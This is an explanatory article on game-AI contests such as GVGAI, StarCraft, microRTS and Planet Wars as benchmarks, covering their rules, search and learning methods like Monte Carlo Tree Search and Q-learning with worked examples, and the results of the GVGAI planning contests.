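# Game-AI competitions as benchmarks: what GVGAI, StarCraft and similar contests measure and what they leave out

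## Game-AI contests and how a planning agent chooses a move

A game-AI contest is a tournament between agents, which are programs that play a game. Researchers, students and hobbyists submit their agents to an organiser, who runs them all on the same software under the same rules and publishes a ranking. These contests grew out of computer chess, whose world championship for programs began in the 1970s. Since about 2000, organisers have set up similar contests for car racing, Super Mario, Ms. Pac-Man, first-person shooters and war games.

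Researchers use these tournaments as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing methods, mostly for practical reasons. Everyone uses the same software, so differences in results should come from the agents rather than from different labs' versions of a game. Trials are also easy to run in large numbers. In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues ranked six agents on four small games by having each agent play each game 500 times. These 12,000 games were only the baseline for the experiments that followed.

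The drawback is that entrants learn to do well on the particular test. Perez-Liebana, who helped found the GVGAI contest, gives the Simulated Car Racing Competition as an example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on GVGAI. Over more than five years, the entries lapped the track increasingly fast, while entrants added more and more knowledge specific to that game. He doubts that an agent strong in one such contest would do better than chance in another, even if the two shared an interface. On this view, the ranking partly measures how well entrants engineer for one game.

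### GVGAI and StarCraft

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) was a direct answer to that complaint. It grew out of a May 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and two chapters that followed in 2013. One of them, *General Video Game Playing*, by Levine, Congdon and colleagues, proposed a contest in which agents would play arcade games they had never seen before, like those on the Atari 2600 console. A contest called General Game Playing already did this for board games, but its organisers give each agent the rules in formal logic. The Dagstuhl group wanted the agent to work out for itself how the game reacts and how to win. They also openly assumed that the value of a player's result directly reflects the player's intelligence. That is a lot to assume, and much of the later evidence about these contests bears on it.

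A contest with unseen games needs a steady supply of new ones. *Towards a Video Game Description Language*, the companion chapter by Ebner, Levine and colleagues, sketched a short text language for writing complete arcade games. Game designers use the language, and the agent never sees it. Tom Schaul, one of the group, built the first working version in Python in 2013. Perez-Liebana and others then rewrote the engine in Java, which made it fast enough for agents to simulate games while playing, and ran the first contest in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives their motive, which was that the best way to stop researchers from relying on game-specific engineering is to make it impossible. By July 2019 the collection held 140 single-player and 60 two-player games. The project's page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, dates the effort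 to 2013–2019.

The StarCraft contests, which are still running, take the opposite approach and use a single game that every entrant knows years in advance. StarCraft is a war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. Each player gathers minerals and gas, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the other side, all at the same time and without turns. A player commands dozens of units, sees only the parts of the map near them (the rest is hidden by "fog of war"), and may need many minutes to find out whether an early decision was good. Entrants may build as much knowledge of StarCraft as they like into their agents, which they call bots. The difficulty therefore comes from the game's depth rather than, as in GVGAI, from not knowing which game comes next.

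### A small game as an example

One of GVGAI's games, Aliens, is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. It is a version of Space Invaders, and Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* prints its complete definition in 37 lines. The player's ship sits at the bottom of the board. Aliens enter at the top, move sideways, drop a row whenever they reach the edge, and occasionally release bombs. The player's three actions are Left, Right and Shoot, and only one of the player's bullets can be in the air at a time. Hitting an alien earns 2 points, and hitting one of the blocks that shelter the ship earns 1 point. If the ship is destroyed, the player loses 1 point and the game. The player wins when no aliens remain and no more are due to arrive.

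The state is everything true of the game at one moment: the positions of the ship, aliens, blocks, bullets and bombs, the score, and the number of aliens still to come. An action takes the game from one state to the next. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) adds two more parts of the standard mathematical description, a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which in Aliens is the score and the final win or loss. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

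The observation is what the contest shows the agent, and it can leave out parts of the state. In Aliens, the agent receives a list of objects, each with a position and a type number. The list omits the portals from which the aliens emerge, because the game's definition marks them as hidden. It also doesn't explain the type numbers, so the agent isn't told that type 6, say, is a bomb.

In GVGAI's planning contests, the agent also gets a forward model, a simulator of the game that it can call while choosing a move. The agent can copy the current state and then call *advance*, which takes an action and moves the copy one step forward. The real game pauses while the agent decides, but only for 40 milliseconds per move. Planning means choosing a move by simulating possible futures in this way, whereas learning means improving a policy from experience of play, with no such simulator supplied.

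Each call to *advance* returns one possible next state, drawn at random. In Aliens, for example, an alien drops a bomb with probability 0.01 each time it acts, so two calls from the same state with the same action can give different results.

### Monte Carlo Tree Search

A planning agent doesn't have time to try every sequence of actions, so it has to choose which ones to simulate. With three actions available at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. Perez-Liebana and Gaina, in *Planning in GVGAI*, report that a standard planning agent makes an average of 480 calls to the forward model in the 40 milliseconds it has to choose a move, which is enough to simulate 48 sequences of ten steps each.

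Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, chooses a move by keeping statistics. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who devised its most common form, explain in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* how this can save work. If the search could discard half of the actions at every level, looking *D* steps ahead would take (1/2)^*D* of the original work, or about a thousandth for ten steps.

The agent builds a tree whose root is the current game state and whose branches are actions. It repeats four steps until its time runs out.

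1. Selection. Starting at the root, the agent walks down the tree it has built so far, picking at each node the action that a formula (below) scores highest, until it comes to a node where it has not yet tried every action.
2. Expansion. It tries one of the missing actions there and adds a node for the result.
3. Rollout. From that new node it plays on in the forward model with random actions, until the game ends or a fixed depth stops it.
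4. Backing up. It gives the final position a value and passes that value back up the path. Every node on the way adds one to its visit count and adjusts its average.

Browne and colleagues consider it a great benefit of MCTS that the agent needs only the result at the end of each rollout, not a way to evaluate intermediate positions. GVGAI removes part of that benefit because its games are too long to play out in 40 milliseconds. The sample agent that comes with the software stops ten actions from the root and uses the game score as the value, rescaled between the lowest and highest scores from its simulations, with a large bonus for a win and a large penalty for a loss.

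The printed levels of Aliens are eleven rows high and a bullet climbs one row per step, so a shot at an alien in the top row lands at the edge of the agent's ten-step lookahead. The shelter blocks are only one to three rows above the ship. In nearly every simulation, the agent therefore gains a quick, certain point by shooting its own cover, while it gains the 2 points for a distant alien only when a shot happens to hit.

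The selection formula comes from the study of the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may never discover that another one is better, and a gambler who keeps testing all of them wastes money on bad ones. The rule called UCB1 settles the conflict by giving each action *a* in state *s* the score

Q(s,a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

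and choosing the action with the highest. Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action *a*. N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through *s*, and N(s,a) the number that then took *a*. The second term is a bonus for neglect. It falls each time the agent tries the action and creeps up whenever it tries something else. The constant C sets how much the bonus counts, and √2 is the usual value when results lie between 0 and 1.

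Suppose the agent in Aliens has run 30 simulations from the present state. Fifteen began with Left and averaged 0.60, ten began with Right and averaged 0.50, and five began with Shoot and averaged 0.40. With ln 30 ≈ 3.40 and C = √2 the scores are:

| Action | Visits | Average | Bonus | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 15 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Right | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Shoot | 5 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

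The 31st simulation goes to Shoot, even though it has the lowest average, because five random rollouts are too few to judge it reliably. If Shoot keeps averaging 0.40, the agent will simulate it three times in a row, and then Right will have the higher score (1.336 against 1.335) and get the 34th simulation. With C = 0, the agent would simulate Left every time and never find out whether Shoot's five rollouts had been unlucky.

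If time runs out after the 30th simulation, though, the agent plays Left, because it uses different rules to choose what to simulate and what to play. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas, 2016) uses an MCTS agent that plays the action with the most visits, since a high count is hard to get by luck. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, Sironi and colleagues, 2016) uses one that plays the action with the highest average. Both rules pick Left here. Perez-Liebana and Gaina also mention using UCB1 for the final choice, which would fire the gun in this position.

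All three UCB1 scores in the table exceed 1, the most a simulation can return, because the bonus is a deliberately generous margin of error. If results are independent, the probability that an action's average is off by more than the bonus in a given direction is at most 1/N(s)⁴, which for 30 simulations is 1 in 810,000. When simulations are scarce, the bonuses are much larger than the differences between the averages, so the search spreads its playthroughs almost evenly. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as simulations accumulate, but that is a long-run result, and 48 playthroughs are far too few to rely on it. Soemers and colleagues found that in some GVGAI games an agent must move before it can complete even one simulation per available action, and they say MCTS then plays nearly at random.

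Basic Monte Carlo tree search seldom does well on its own outside board games. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) review work since 2012 in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* and conclude that real-time games and games with very many possible moves often require changing the algorithm or combining it with other techniques.

### Open-loop search and rolling horizon evolution

One such change deals with chance. Suppose the agent simulates Right and an alien happens to drop a bomb onto the new square. If the agent stores the resulting state in the tree and starts from it on every later visit, every later simulation of Right will include that bomb, although in the real game the bomb will most likely not fall.

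Closed-loop search, which ties its nodes to particular states, can fix this by giving each possible outcome its own node. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues call it the only really "correct" approach, but warn that in a game full of chance, visits spread over so many nodes that none gets enough. Open-loop search stores only the root state. Each node stands for a sequence of actions, such as "Right, then Shoot", and holds only the visit count and average for that sequence. On every visit the agent re-simulates the sequence from the current state, so the bomb falls in some runs and not in others, and the average includes both.

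Open-loop search needs extra calls to the forward model because the agent repeats the opening steps each time. It also averages over situations that call for different replies. "Right, then Shoot" gets one average, even if shooting is excellent when no bomb falls and fatal when one does. In a game without chance, open-loop and closed-loop search give the same result. In GVGAI, where most games involve chance and time is very short, open-loop search has proved worthwhile despite this averaging, and an open-loop method won the first contest in 2014.

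Rolling horizon evolution searches over whole action sequences instead of building a tree. The agent starts with a few random sequences of fixed length. The sample version in the GVGAI software uses seven actions, for example Right, Right, Shoot, Left, Left, Shoot, Right. The agent plays each sequence through in the forward model and uses the value of the final state as that sequence's fitness. It keeps the best sequences and makes new ones by mixing two parents action by action and occasionally changing an action at random. It tests these and repeats the process until its time is up. Then it plays the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, and starts again from the resulting state. Engineers have long used a similar method, called model predictive control, to control industrial processes.

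At 480 calls per move, an agent with seven-step sequences can test about 68 of the 2,187 that three actions allow. Liu and colleagues note that the method is simple and quick, and that every simulation looks ahead to the full depth, while the tree in MCTS usually reaches less far than its rollouts do. But the method doesn't pool results across simulations. In the worked decision above, the choice of Left was based on fifteen simulations, whereas here a single lucky playthrough may make one sequence rank first. Liu and colleagues suspect that with so few simulations the tree's statistics are not very informative anyway. For two-player games they add a second population of sequences for the opponent, which evolves to make the first one fail.

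### Planning with a forward model and playing without one

Every number in the worked decision came from the forward model, since the averages are taken over games simulated with *advance*. The fitness values in rolling horizon evolution come from the forward model too. Baier points out in *Research Summary* that MCTS does not need an explicit transition function, only a way to generate samples from it. An agent can therefore plan in Aliens without knowing that bombs fall with probability 0.01, as long as they fall that often in its simulations.

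The simulator also has to be fast. Liu and colleagues restrict their method to games whose forward model runs much faster than real time. GVGAI meets that condition because its games are tiny. StarCraft has no function that lets a bot copy the game and try out a plan, so a bot's author who wants to use search must first write a simplified simulator of the game.

A learned policy gets its numbers from games it has really played. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action, much as MCTS does, but corrects it after every actual move:

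Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here *r* is the reward from the move, *s′* is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate for Shoot in some state is 0.5, the shot brings 2 points, and the best estimate in the next state is 1.0, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.74. The agent updates the estimate from the observed result of the shot, so it doesn't need to simulate the shot first.

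The learner has no copy of the game to experiment on, so it learns that bombs kill only by losing ships in actual play. It also cannot return to a state and try another action. A shot fired now may earn its points only ten moves later, and it takes many games for the estimates to reflect the shot's value. Practical systems replace the list of estimates with a neural network because most states in a video game never come up twice.

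Once training is over, the agent can choose a move by consulting its estimates once, which suits short decision times well. But Liu and colleagues note that deep Q-learning, the neural-network version, needs extensive training before it plays well, while a planner needs none. Perez-Liebana notes that in Atari research a program usually learns one game at a time and has to train again for the next, forgetting the first. In a game it has never seen, a planner with a forward model can play sensibly from the first move, while a learner without one has to start by trying actions without knowing what they do.

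## What the rules give the agent

A contest's organisers largely determine whether planners or learners will have the easier time by choosing what the agent sees at each step, whether it can call a simulator, how much computing time it gets and how much it may train. Readers can tell from these rules which methods are possible in a contest, but not which of them win.

The table compares six contests, using the latest edition of each one's rules. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted the general game playing contest from 2005 to 2016, and the contest's row follows the organisers' 2013 description. "RTS" stands for real-time strategy, the type of war game that includes StarCraft.

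| Contest | Game known or unseen | Observation | Forward model | Decision time | Practice allowed | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI planning (2018) | Unseen | List of objects with type numbers | Supplied | 40 ms | At home on other games; 1 second before each game | None, or one other agent in the two-player track |
| GVGAI learning (2018) | Known games, unseen levels | Screenshot and score | None | 100 ms | Unlimited, at home, on two levels per game | None |
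| AAAI general game playing (2013) | Unseen, but the agent receives the full rules | Full state | The agent builds it from the rules | Usually tens of seconds | A set period before each match | Other agents, or none in puzzles |
| AIIDE StarCraft (2025) | Known | Only what the bot's own units can see | None | 42 ms per frame, with tolerances | Unlimited, at home; saved files between rounds | Other entrants |
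| microRTS, classic track (2025) | Known game and maps, plus some hidden maps | Full state | Supplied | 100 ms | Unlimited, at home; 1 hour on each new map | Other entrants and four standard bots |
| Planet Wars RTS (2025) | Known game, variable settings | Full state | Supplied in one programming language | 50 ms, but late moves count | Unlimited, at home | Other entrants and supplied agents |

### GVGAI: games whose rules the agent never reads

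GVGAI's games are text files in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A definition has four parts, and a cut-down version of Aliens, with one kind of alien and no graphics, shows all of them:

```
SpriteSet
    base   > Immovable
    avatar > FlakAvatar stype=sam
    sam    > Missile orientation=UP singleton=True
    bomb   > Missile orientation=DOWN speed=0.5
    alien  > Bomber stype=bomb prob=0.01 cooldown=3 speed=0.8
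    portal > SpawnPoint stype=alien cooldown=16 total=20 hidden=True
InteractionSet
    alien  EOS  > turnAround
    base   sam  > killBoth scoreChange=1
    base   bomb > killBoth
    avatar bomb > killSprite scoreChange=-1
    alien  sam  > killSprite scoreChange=2
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
    MultiSpriteCounter stype1=portal stype2=alien limit=0 win=True
LevelMapping
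    0 > base
    1 > portal
    A > avatar
```

The Sprite Set lists the kinds of object in the game, called sprites. The player's ship is a `FlakAvatar`, which moves sideways and fires the sprite `sam`, and `singleton=True` allows only one bullet in the air at a time. The Interaction Set defines what happens when two sprites collide or when one reaches the edge of the screen (`EOS`). Under its last line, the engine removes an alien and adds 2 points when a bullet hits it. The Termination Set ends the game with a loss when no ship is left and with a win when no portals or aliens remain. The engine uses the mapping to read a level, which is a separate text file with one character per square.

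Words such as `Bomber` and `killBoth` name behaviours that programmers have already written into the GVGAI software. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who wants a new kind of behaviour must first program it into the engine. This design also limits how unfamiliar an unseen game can be, because every game recombines a stock of parts that entrants can study in advance. Entrants who don't know the next game still know that its objects will move in straight lines, chase, flee, spawn or sit still.

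The agent never sees this file. At each step, it can query the score, the time, the legal actions, its own position and resources, and a history of collisions, as well as the list of objects. The software also sorts objects into broad categories such as static objects, non-player characters, portals and resources. Liu's *Learning in GVGAI* prints part of one such observation. At step 150, with the score at 8, it includes an object of category 6 and type 11 at position 150:40 on a board of 230 by 200 units. Each square is 10 units wide, so the object is 15 squares from the left edge and 4 from the top. The agent has to find out whether touching it is good or fatal.

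A forward model makes it fairly easy to find out what touching an object does, since a planner can steer a simulated ship into it first. The forward model also makes up for some of what the observation leaves out. The portals in Aliens are missing from the object list, but new aliens still arrive in the simulations because *advance* runs the game itself.

The agent has 1 second to set itself up and then 40 milliseconds for each move. If it answers after 40 but within 50 milliseconds, the engine discards the move and plays *nil*, which does nothing. If it takes more than 50, the organisers disqualify it. In Aliens, a discarded move leaves the ship where it is for one step, which matters only if a bomb is about to land. Disqualification is a far larger penalty, so a careful author stops the search early. At the average of 480 simulator calls per move, stopping 5 milliseconds early gives up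 60 calls, or six of the 48 ten-step playthroughs.

In the two-player track, both agents move at once, and the forward model needs an action for each of them. An agent must therefore guess the other player's move, and the accuracy of its simulations depends on that guess. Perez-Liebana and colleagues add that some of these games are competitive and others cooperative, and that the organisers never tell the agents which. An agent that assumes the other player is hostile may therefore work against its own partner.

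Entrants prepare on public sets of ten games with five levels each. They can also submit to a server that runs their agent on ten secret "validation" games and shows a provisional ranking with the games' names removed. Entrants can use those results to tune their agents without knowing what the games are. The final ranking comes from another ten secret games, which entrants cannot tune against.

### GVGAI's learning track

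In the learning track, the organisers took the forward model away. The two editions, in 2017 and 2018, had quite different rules.

In 2017 the agent could choose at every step between a text version of the object list and a screenshot. It had five minutes to learn each game on three levels, and the organisers then tested it ten times on each of two levels it had not seen. A game could last up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that used its full 40 milliseconds per step would take 40 seconds to play a full-length game and could finish only seven in five minutes. It could play more games by answering faster or abandoning games early, but it would still have little play to learn from.

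According to Liu, no entry performed reasonably well, and the organisers rewrote the rules. For 2018 they published three games, with two levels of each, a month before the deadline. Entrants could train at home for as long as they liked on any hardware. The organisers then tested the agents on three secret levels of each game, with 100 milliseconds per move. Agents no longer received the object list and worked from the screenshot and the score.

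In the 2018 contest, only the levels were unseen, although Liu's comparison of the GVGAI environments lists playing unseen games as a feature they all share. The contest therefore tested whether a policy learned on two levels carried over to other levels of the same game, which is narrower than GVGAI's original aim. The ban on simulation also seems to have applied only at the contest. The rules Liu describes would not have stopped an entrant from running a planner on the three public games at home and training a network to copy its moves.

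### General game playing: the rules as a message

The general game playing contest also used unseen games, but it gave each agent the complete rules. According to *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013), a central program called the game manager sends each player a start message containing its role (White or Black in chess, for example), a formal description of the game, and two time limits: a "start clock" for the time before play begins and a "play clock" for each move. The manager then collects the players' moves, works out the result, and repeats this until the game ends.

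The description is written in the Game Description Language, a form of logic. One rule for tic-tac-toe amounts to "a cell holds an X in the next state if it is blank now and White marks it". Other rules define the starting position, the legal moves, the end of the game and each player's payoff. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines to describe, and chess takes several hundred.

The rules are enough to build an exact simulator, because applying them to the current position and a set of moves gives the next position. The simulator's speed depends on how the entrant builds it. Reasoning through the logic line by line is slow, and Genesereth and Björnsson note that compiling the description into an efficient program can speed a player up by orders of magnitude. Building a better simulator was part of the contest in general game playing, whereas GVGAI gives every planner the same one.

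Having the text of the rules also lets an agent analyse a game's structure, which a ready-made simulator does not. Genesereth and Björnsson's example is "hodgepodge", a game made by combining several independent games. An agent that only simulates has to search the combinations of moves, so two games with ten moves each become one game with a hundred. By analysing the rules, an agent may notice that the two games never affect each other and search them separately. As of 2013, researchers had published algorithms for finding such structure, but no one had used them effectively in the contest.

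Agents could use the start clock to practise. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, used it to play against itself and decide how much weight to give general rules of thumb, such as limiting the opponent's moves. In the 2006 final, it gave that rule a high weight in a variant of checkers in which captures are compulsory. It then sacrificed its own pieces, usually with no chance of recapturing, because that was the best way it found to limit its opponent's moves.

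Agents had much longer to think than in GVGAI, usually tens of seconds per move. Twenty seconds is 500 times as long as a GVGAI planner gets. The game model had no chance or hidden information, so once an agent had read the rules, the only thing it didn't know was its opponents' next moves.

AAAI (2010) advertised the contest as a test on "previously unseen games". As in GVGAI, many of them were variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. An agent's author could therefore expect similar games without being able to prepare for the exact ones.

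### StarCraft at AIIDE

AIIDE, an annual conference on AI and interactive entertainment, hosts the longest-running of the current StarCraft contests. Its *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* (2026) announced the eighteenth contest and refers entrants to a website for the rules. The call lists scripting (hand-written sequences of behaviour) among the techniques the contest is meant to exhibit, whereas GVGAI's founders set out to exclude it.

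The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's 2025 *Tournament Rules* specify one-on-one matches between bots in StarCraft: Brood War 1.16.1, with fog of war on. Bots play through BWAPI, a programming interface that reports the state of the game and carries out orders. By default, BWAPI reports only the visible parts of the game, so a unit that goes back into the fog disappears from the report. BWAPI also has a flag that reveals everything, but the rules require bots to keep it off. A bot that has seen six tanks retreat into the fog must therefore remember them itself and guess where they went.

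StarCraft runs at 24 frames per second, so a bot should finish its work for each frame within 42 milliseconds. It loses the game if it spends more than 10 seconds on any one frame, more than 1 second on each of 10 frames, or more than 55 milliseconds on each of 320 frames. A frame that takes between 42 and 55 milliseconds exceeds the limit but doesn't count towards a loss.

A bot could use these tolerances deliberately. A game can last up to 86,400 frames, or one hour of play, after which the in-game score decides the winner. Within the rules, a bot could take almost 10 seconds on nine of those frames and almost 1 second on another 310, for a total of about 400 seconds of extra thinking. Its author could save that time for a few important decisions, such as whether to attack. GVGAI agents can't save up extra time this way, since one answer after 50 milliseconds disqualifies the agent.

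A StarCraft bot can also learn from one round to the next. The tournament is a round robin, and in each round every bot plays every other on one map before they all move to the next. Each bot can write files to the organisers' server during its games, but it cannot read them until the round ends, when the organisers copy them into a folder that it can read from then on. The folder is empty in the first round. Its contents must stay under 1 gigabyte, or the organisers delete them.

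The rules recommend keeping one file per opponent, with the map, wins and losses, and whatever else the bot needs. If a bot has three opening plans and records which one it used in each game, then from the second round on it can use those results to choose an opening against each opponent. This is the slot-machine problem from Monte Carlo Tree Search again, with openings as the machines, and the UCB1 formula would work here too. The bot learns only about its opponents this way, so it must already be able to play StarCraft when it enters.

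Entrants to the StarCraft contest can learn a lot before it starts. The organisers publish every entry's source code and all the recorded games afterwards, so next year's entrants can practise against this year's bots. Because the 1998 game is known in advance, the rules can also specify which of its bugs entrants may exploit. They permit eight by name, including the "mineral walk", and forbid all others, giving five examples, such as sliding buildings across the map.

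### Two smaller war games with a simulator

The organisers of the microRTS AI competition (2025) set it up because StarCraft requires so much engineering that research comes second. MicroRTS is a minimal war game on a small grid, and its agents have a forward model, which the organisers call a key difference from the StarCraft contests. They used to run separate tracks for hidden information and chance, but dropped both for lack of entrants. In 2025 the classic track was fully observable and had no randomness, and an informal track used the same settings with looser time limits.

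The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) give each bot 100 milliseconds per game cycle. Both bots run on the same computer, so each must stop all computation when its time is up. The first time a bot meets a new map, it gets one hour, equal to the computing time for 36,000 cycles, to use in any way, such as simulating games to find a good strategy. It can save the results to files for later games. Unlike StarCraft bots, it cannot add to these files afterward, so it can use them to prepare for a map but not to adapt to an opponent.

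The contest uses ten public maps, plus some hidden ones to discourage entrants from writing a fixed strategy for each map. But the organisers know the hidden maps and enter bots of their own, so they report results on those maps for scientific interest only and leave them out of the ranking. An entrant can therefore memorise good openings for the public maps without a ranking penalty, although this goes against the spirit of the contest.

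Different rules can give agents much more time to decide in the same game. *Competition Rules* describes a separate microRTS contest that is open to agents that consult language models. Agents play on one known 8-by-8 map against the same six opponents in the same order, and have 15 minutes per game. If a game runs its full 1,500 cycles, that comes to 600 milliseconds per cycle.

Planet Wars is a two-player game in which players send ships between planets to capture them. *IEEE CoG 2025 Specifics* (planet-wars-rts, 2025) sets the game at 20 steps a second, which gives agents 50 milliseconds per decision. Unusually, the game carries on when an agent is late, so the agent's order takes effect in a situation that has already changed. If both agents answer quickly, the game speeds up. An agent can therefore weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the disadvantage of acting late, whereas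 GVGAI has a hard cutoff at 50 milliseconds.

The Planet Wars organisers also draw some of the game's settings at random from published ranges, and IEEE CoG's *Planet Wars AI Challenge* announced that maps withheld from entrants would decide the ranking. This falls between StarCraft's fixed game and GVGAI's unseen ones, since entrants know the game but can't tune an agent to one version of it. The 2025 edition at the GECCO conference also had a partially observable mode, and in the version IEEE CoG announced, players could not see how many ships were on enemy planets.

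### Four degrees of access to a simulator

The table's column on forward models simplifies a difference of degree. Entrants get the most help when the organisers supply a simulator, as in GVGAI's planning track and microRTS. The simulator is the game's own code, so it applies the rules without error, and entrants don't have to build one. It doesn't predict the opponent's choices, however. A microRTS agent can compute the exact result of any pair of moves, but it has to guess which move its opponent will make.

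The next degree is a simulator that the entrant can derive from published rules, as in general game playing. It can be just as exact, but someone must write it and make it fast. In Planet Wars, whether the entrant is given a simulator depends on the programming language. The PlanetWars AI Competition's *Submission Instructions* state that the framework in Kotlin, a relative of Java, includes a forward model, while the Python version supports only "reactive agents", which respond to the current state without simulating. The instructions suggest Python for neural networks, which steers planners and learners towards different languages. A Python entrant who wants to plan can translate the public Kotlin code. The forward model is evidently useful, since the winner of the 2026 edition at the AAMAS conference used it to check the consequences of proposed moves (Lucas, 2026, *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE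 WCCI 2026*).

In StarCraft, entrants have to approximate how the game will unfold. CILab's (2018) list of software for a StarCraft contest includes SparCraft, an open-source combat simulator that entrants can build into their bots. It can estimate which of two armies would win a battle, but it does not model the rest of the game, such as mining. Because of fog of war, the bot may also have to guess what is in the enemy army. A bot can therefore search for a good way to fight a battle far more easily than for a good way to play the whole game.

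The last possibility is to learn a simulator from play. The agent records what it saw, what it did and what came next, and trains a predictor on those records. Q-learning, by contrast, never predicts what an action will do. A learned simulator's errors build up over a long simulation. If it predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a GVGAI-length lookahead right only about 60 percent of the time. With enough practice, the method can still work very well. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned its own model without being told the rules and matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. In the 2017 GVGAI learning track, an agent that used its full 40 milliseconds per move would have had 7,500 steps of each game to learn from.

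## Results of the GVGAI planning contests

GVGAI's planning contests ran from 2014 to 2018 and ranked programs on games that entrants did not know in advance. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues write in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* that this secrecy should make the ranking depend on the quality of the algorithms rather than on how cleverly entrants adapt their programs to a game.

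LCU 14, a 2014 entry, was a set of hand-written rules about the objects near the player, some of them specific to games in the public practice set. On those ten public games it won 13 of 50 runs, against 5 for an agent that moved at random. On the ten secret games that decided the contest, it won 54 of 500 runs and came last. The random agent won 78, and an agent that always pressed the "use" button won 55.

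Although knowledge of one game didn't carry over to others, entrants could still write in knowledge of GVGAI games in general. Jerry Lee's JinJerry, which finished second, valued a position by the game score plus bonuses for exploring new squares, approaching resources, approaching exits and keeping away from movable objects. Lee tuned the weights on the public games, and exploration counted five times as much as most of the others. The bonus for avoiding movable objects makes sense if they are bombs, but in Eggomania, where the player has to save falling eggs, it made JinJerry run away from the eggs.

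The organisers made it easier to prepare for GVGAI games in general. They sorted the games into sets by hand so that each set had a similar mix of features, and the final set had no feature that the earlier sets lacked. Testing on unseen games made it impossible to engineer for a single game, but entrants still engineered for the games as a group.

In the 2014 contest, several entrants modified the sample MCTS agent that came with the software, but none of their versions beat the original on any of the three sets of games.

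The first-place agent's win rate fell from 80 percent on the public games to 51 percent on the final ones. Most of the drop probably came from the final games being harder rather than from over-adaptation to the public ones, because the sample MCTS agent, which contains no knowledge of particular games, also fell, from 54 to 32 percent.

### The winners

The organisers held each edition at a research conference and used a new set of secret games each time. Perez-Liebana and colleagues list these winners, with the conferences shown by their initials:

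| Edition | Players | Winner | How it chooses moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIG 2014 | One | OLETS | Open-loop tree search without rollouts |
| GECCO 2015 | One | YOLOBOT | Best-first search or MCTS, depending on the game |
| CIG 2015 | One | Return42 | Path-finding or random walks, depending on the game |
| CEEC 2015 | One | YBCriber | Iterated Width |
| GECCO 2016 | One | YOLOBOT | As in 2015 |
| CIG 2016 | One | MaastCTS2 | MCTS with many additions |
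| WCCI 2016 | Two | ToVo2 | MCTS combined with a learning rule |
| CIG 2016 | Two | Number27 | Evolved action sequences and a map of valuable objects |
| GECCO 2017 | One | YOLOBOT | As in 2015 |
| CEC 2017 | Two | ToVo2 | As in 2016 |
| WCCI 2018 | One | YOLOBOT | As in 2015 |
| FDG 2018 | Two | OLETS | Version for two players |

YOLOBOT won four of the eight one-player editions. In five of the eight, the winner first worked out whether the game involved chance and then picked its search method accordingly.

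### OLETS

Adrien Couëtoux, then at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, wrote OLETS (Open Loop Expectimax Tree Search). Unlike ordinary MCTS, it has no rollouts. Each simulation walks down the tree to a node with an untried action, tries that action, adds one node for the result, and uses the game score there as the node's value.

OLETS also replaces the average in the selection formula. For each node *n*, let N(n) be the number of simulations that passed through it, E(n) the number that ended there, and R(n) the total value of those that ended there. The node's value is

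r(n) = R(n)/N(n) + (1 − E(n)/N(n)) · max r(c)

where the maximum runs over the node's children *c*. (Perez and colleagues print the weight as (1 − E(n))/N(n). That must be a slip, since it would ignore the children whenever exactly one simulation had ended at the node.) The agent then picks the child with the highest r(c) + √( ln N(n) / N(c) ), which is UCB1 with C = 1 and *r* in place of the average. When time runs out, it plays the most visited action.

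Suppose ten simulations have begun with Right. The first stopped after that move with value 0. Of the other nine, four continued with Left or Right and got 0, and five continued with Shoot and got 1. Ordinary MCTS gives Right an average of 0.5, because simulations that tried bad second moves lower the value of a good first move. OLETS gives it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it assumes the agent will play the best second move. But OLETS is more sensitive to luck. If only one of the nine simulations had tried Shoot and got 1, OLETS would still give Right 0.9, while the average would be 0.1.

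Without rollouts, each simulation takes little computation, but the agent doesn't look as far ahead. In Aliens, with three actions, filling the first four levels of the tree takes 426 calls to the forward model. With 480 calls per move, an evenly spread search would barely start on the fifth level, while the sample MCTS agent looks ten steps ahead. OLETS searches deeper along promising branches, but only once it has found some reward. In Camel Race, where the reward comes only at the finish line, OLETS got no ranking points.

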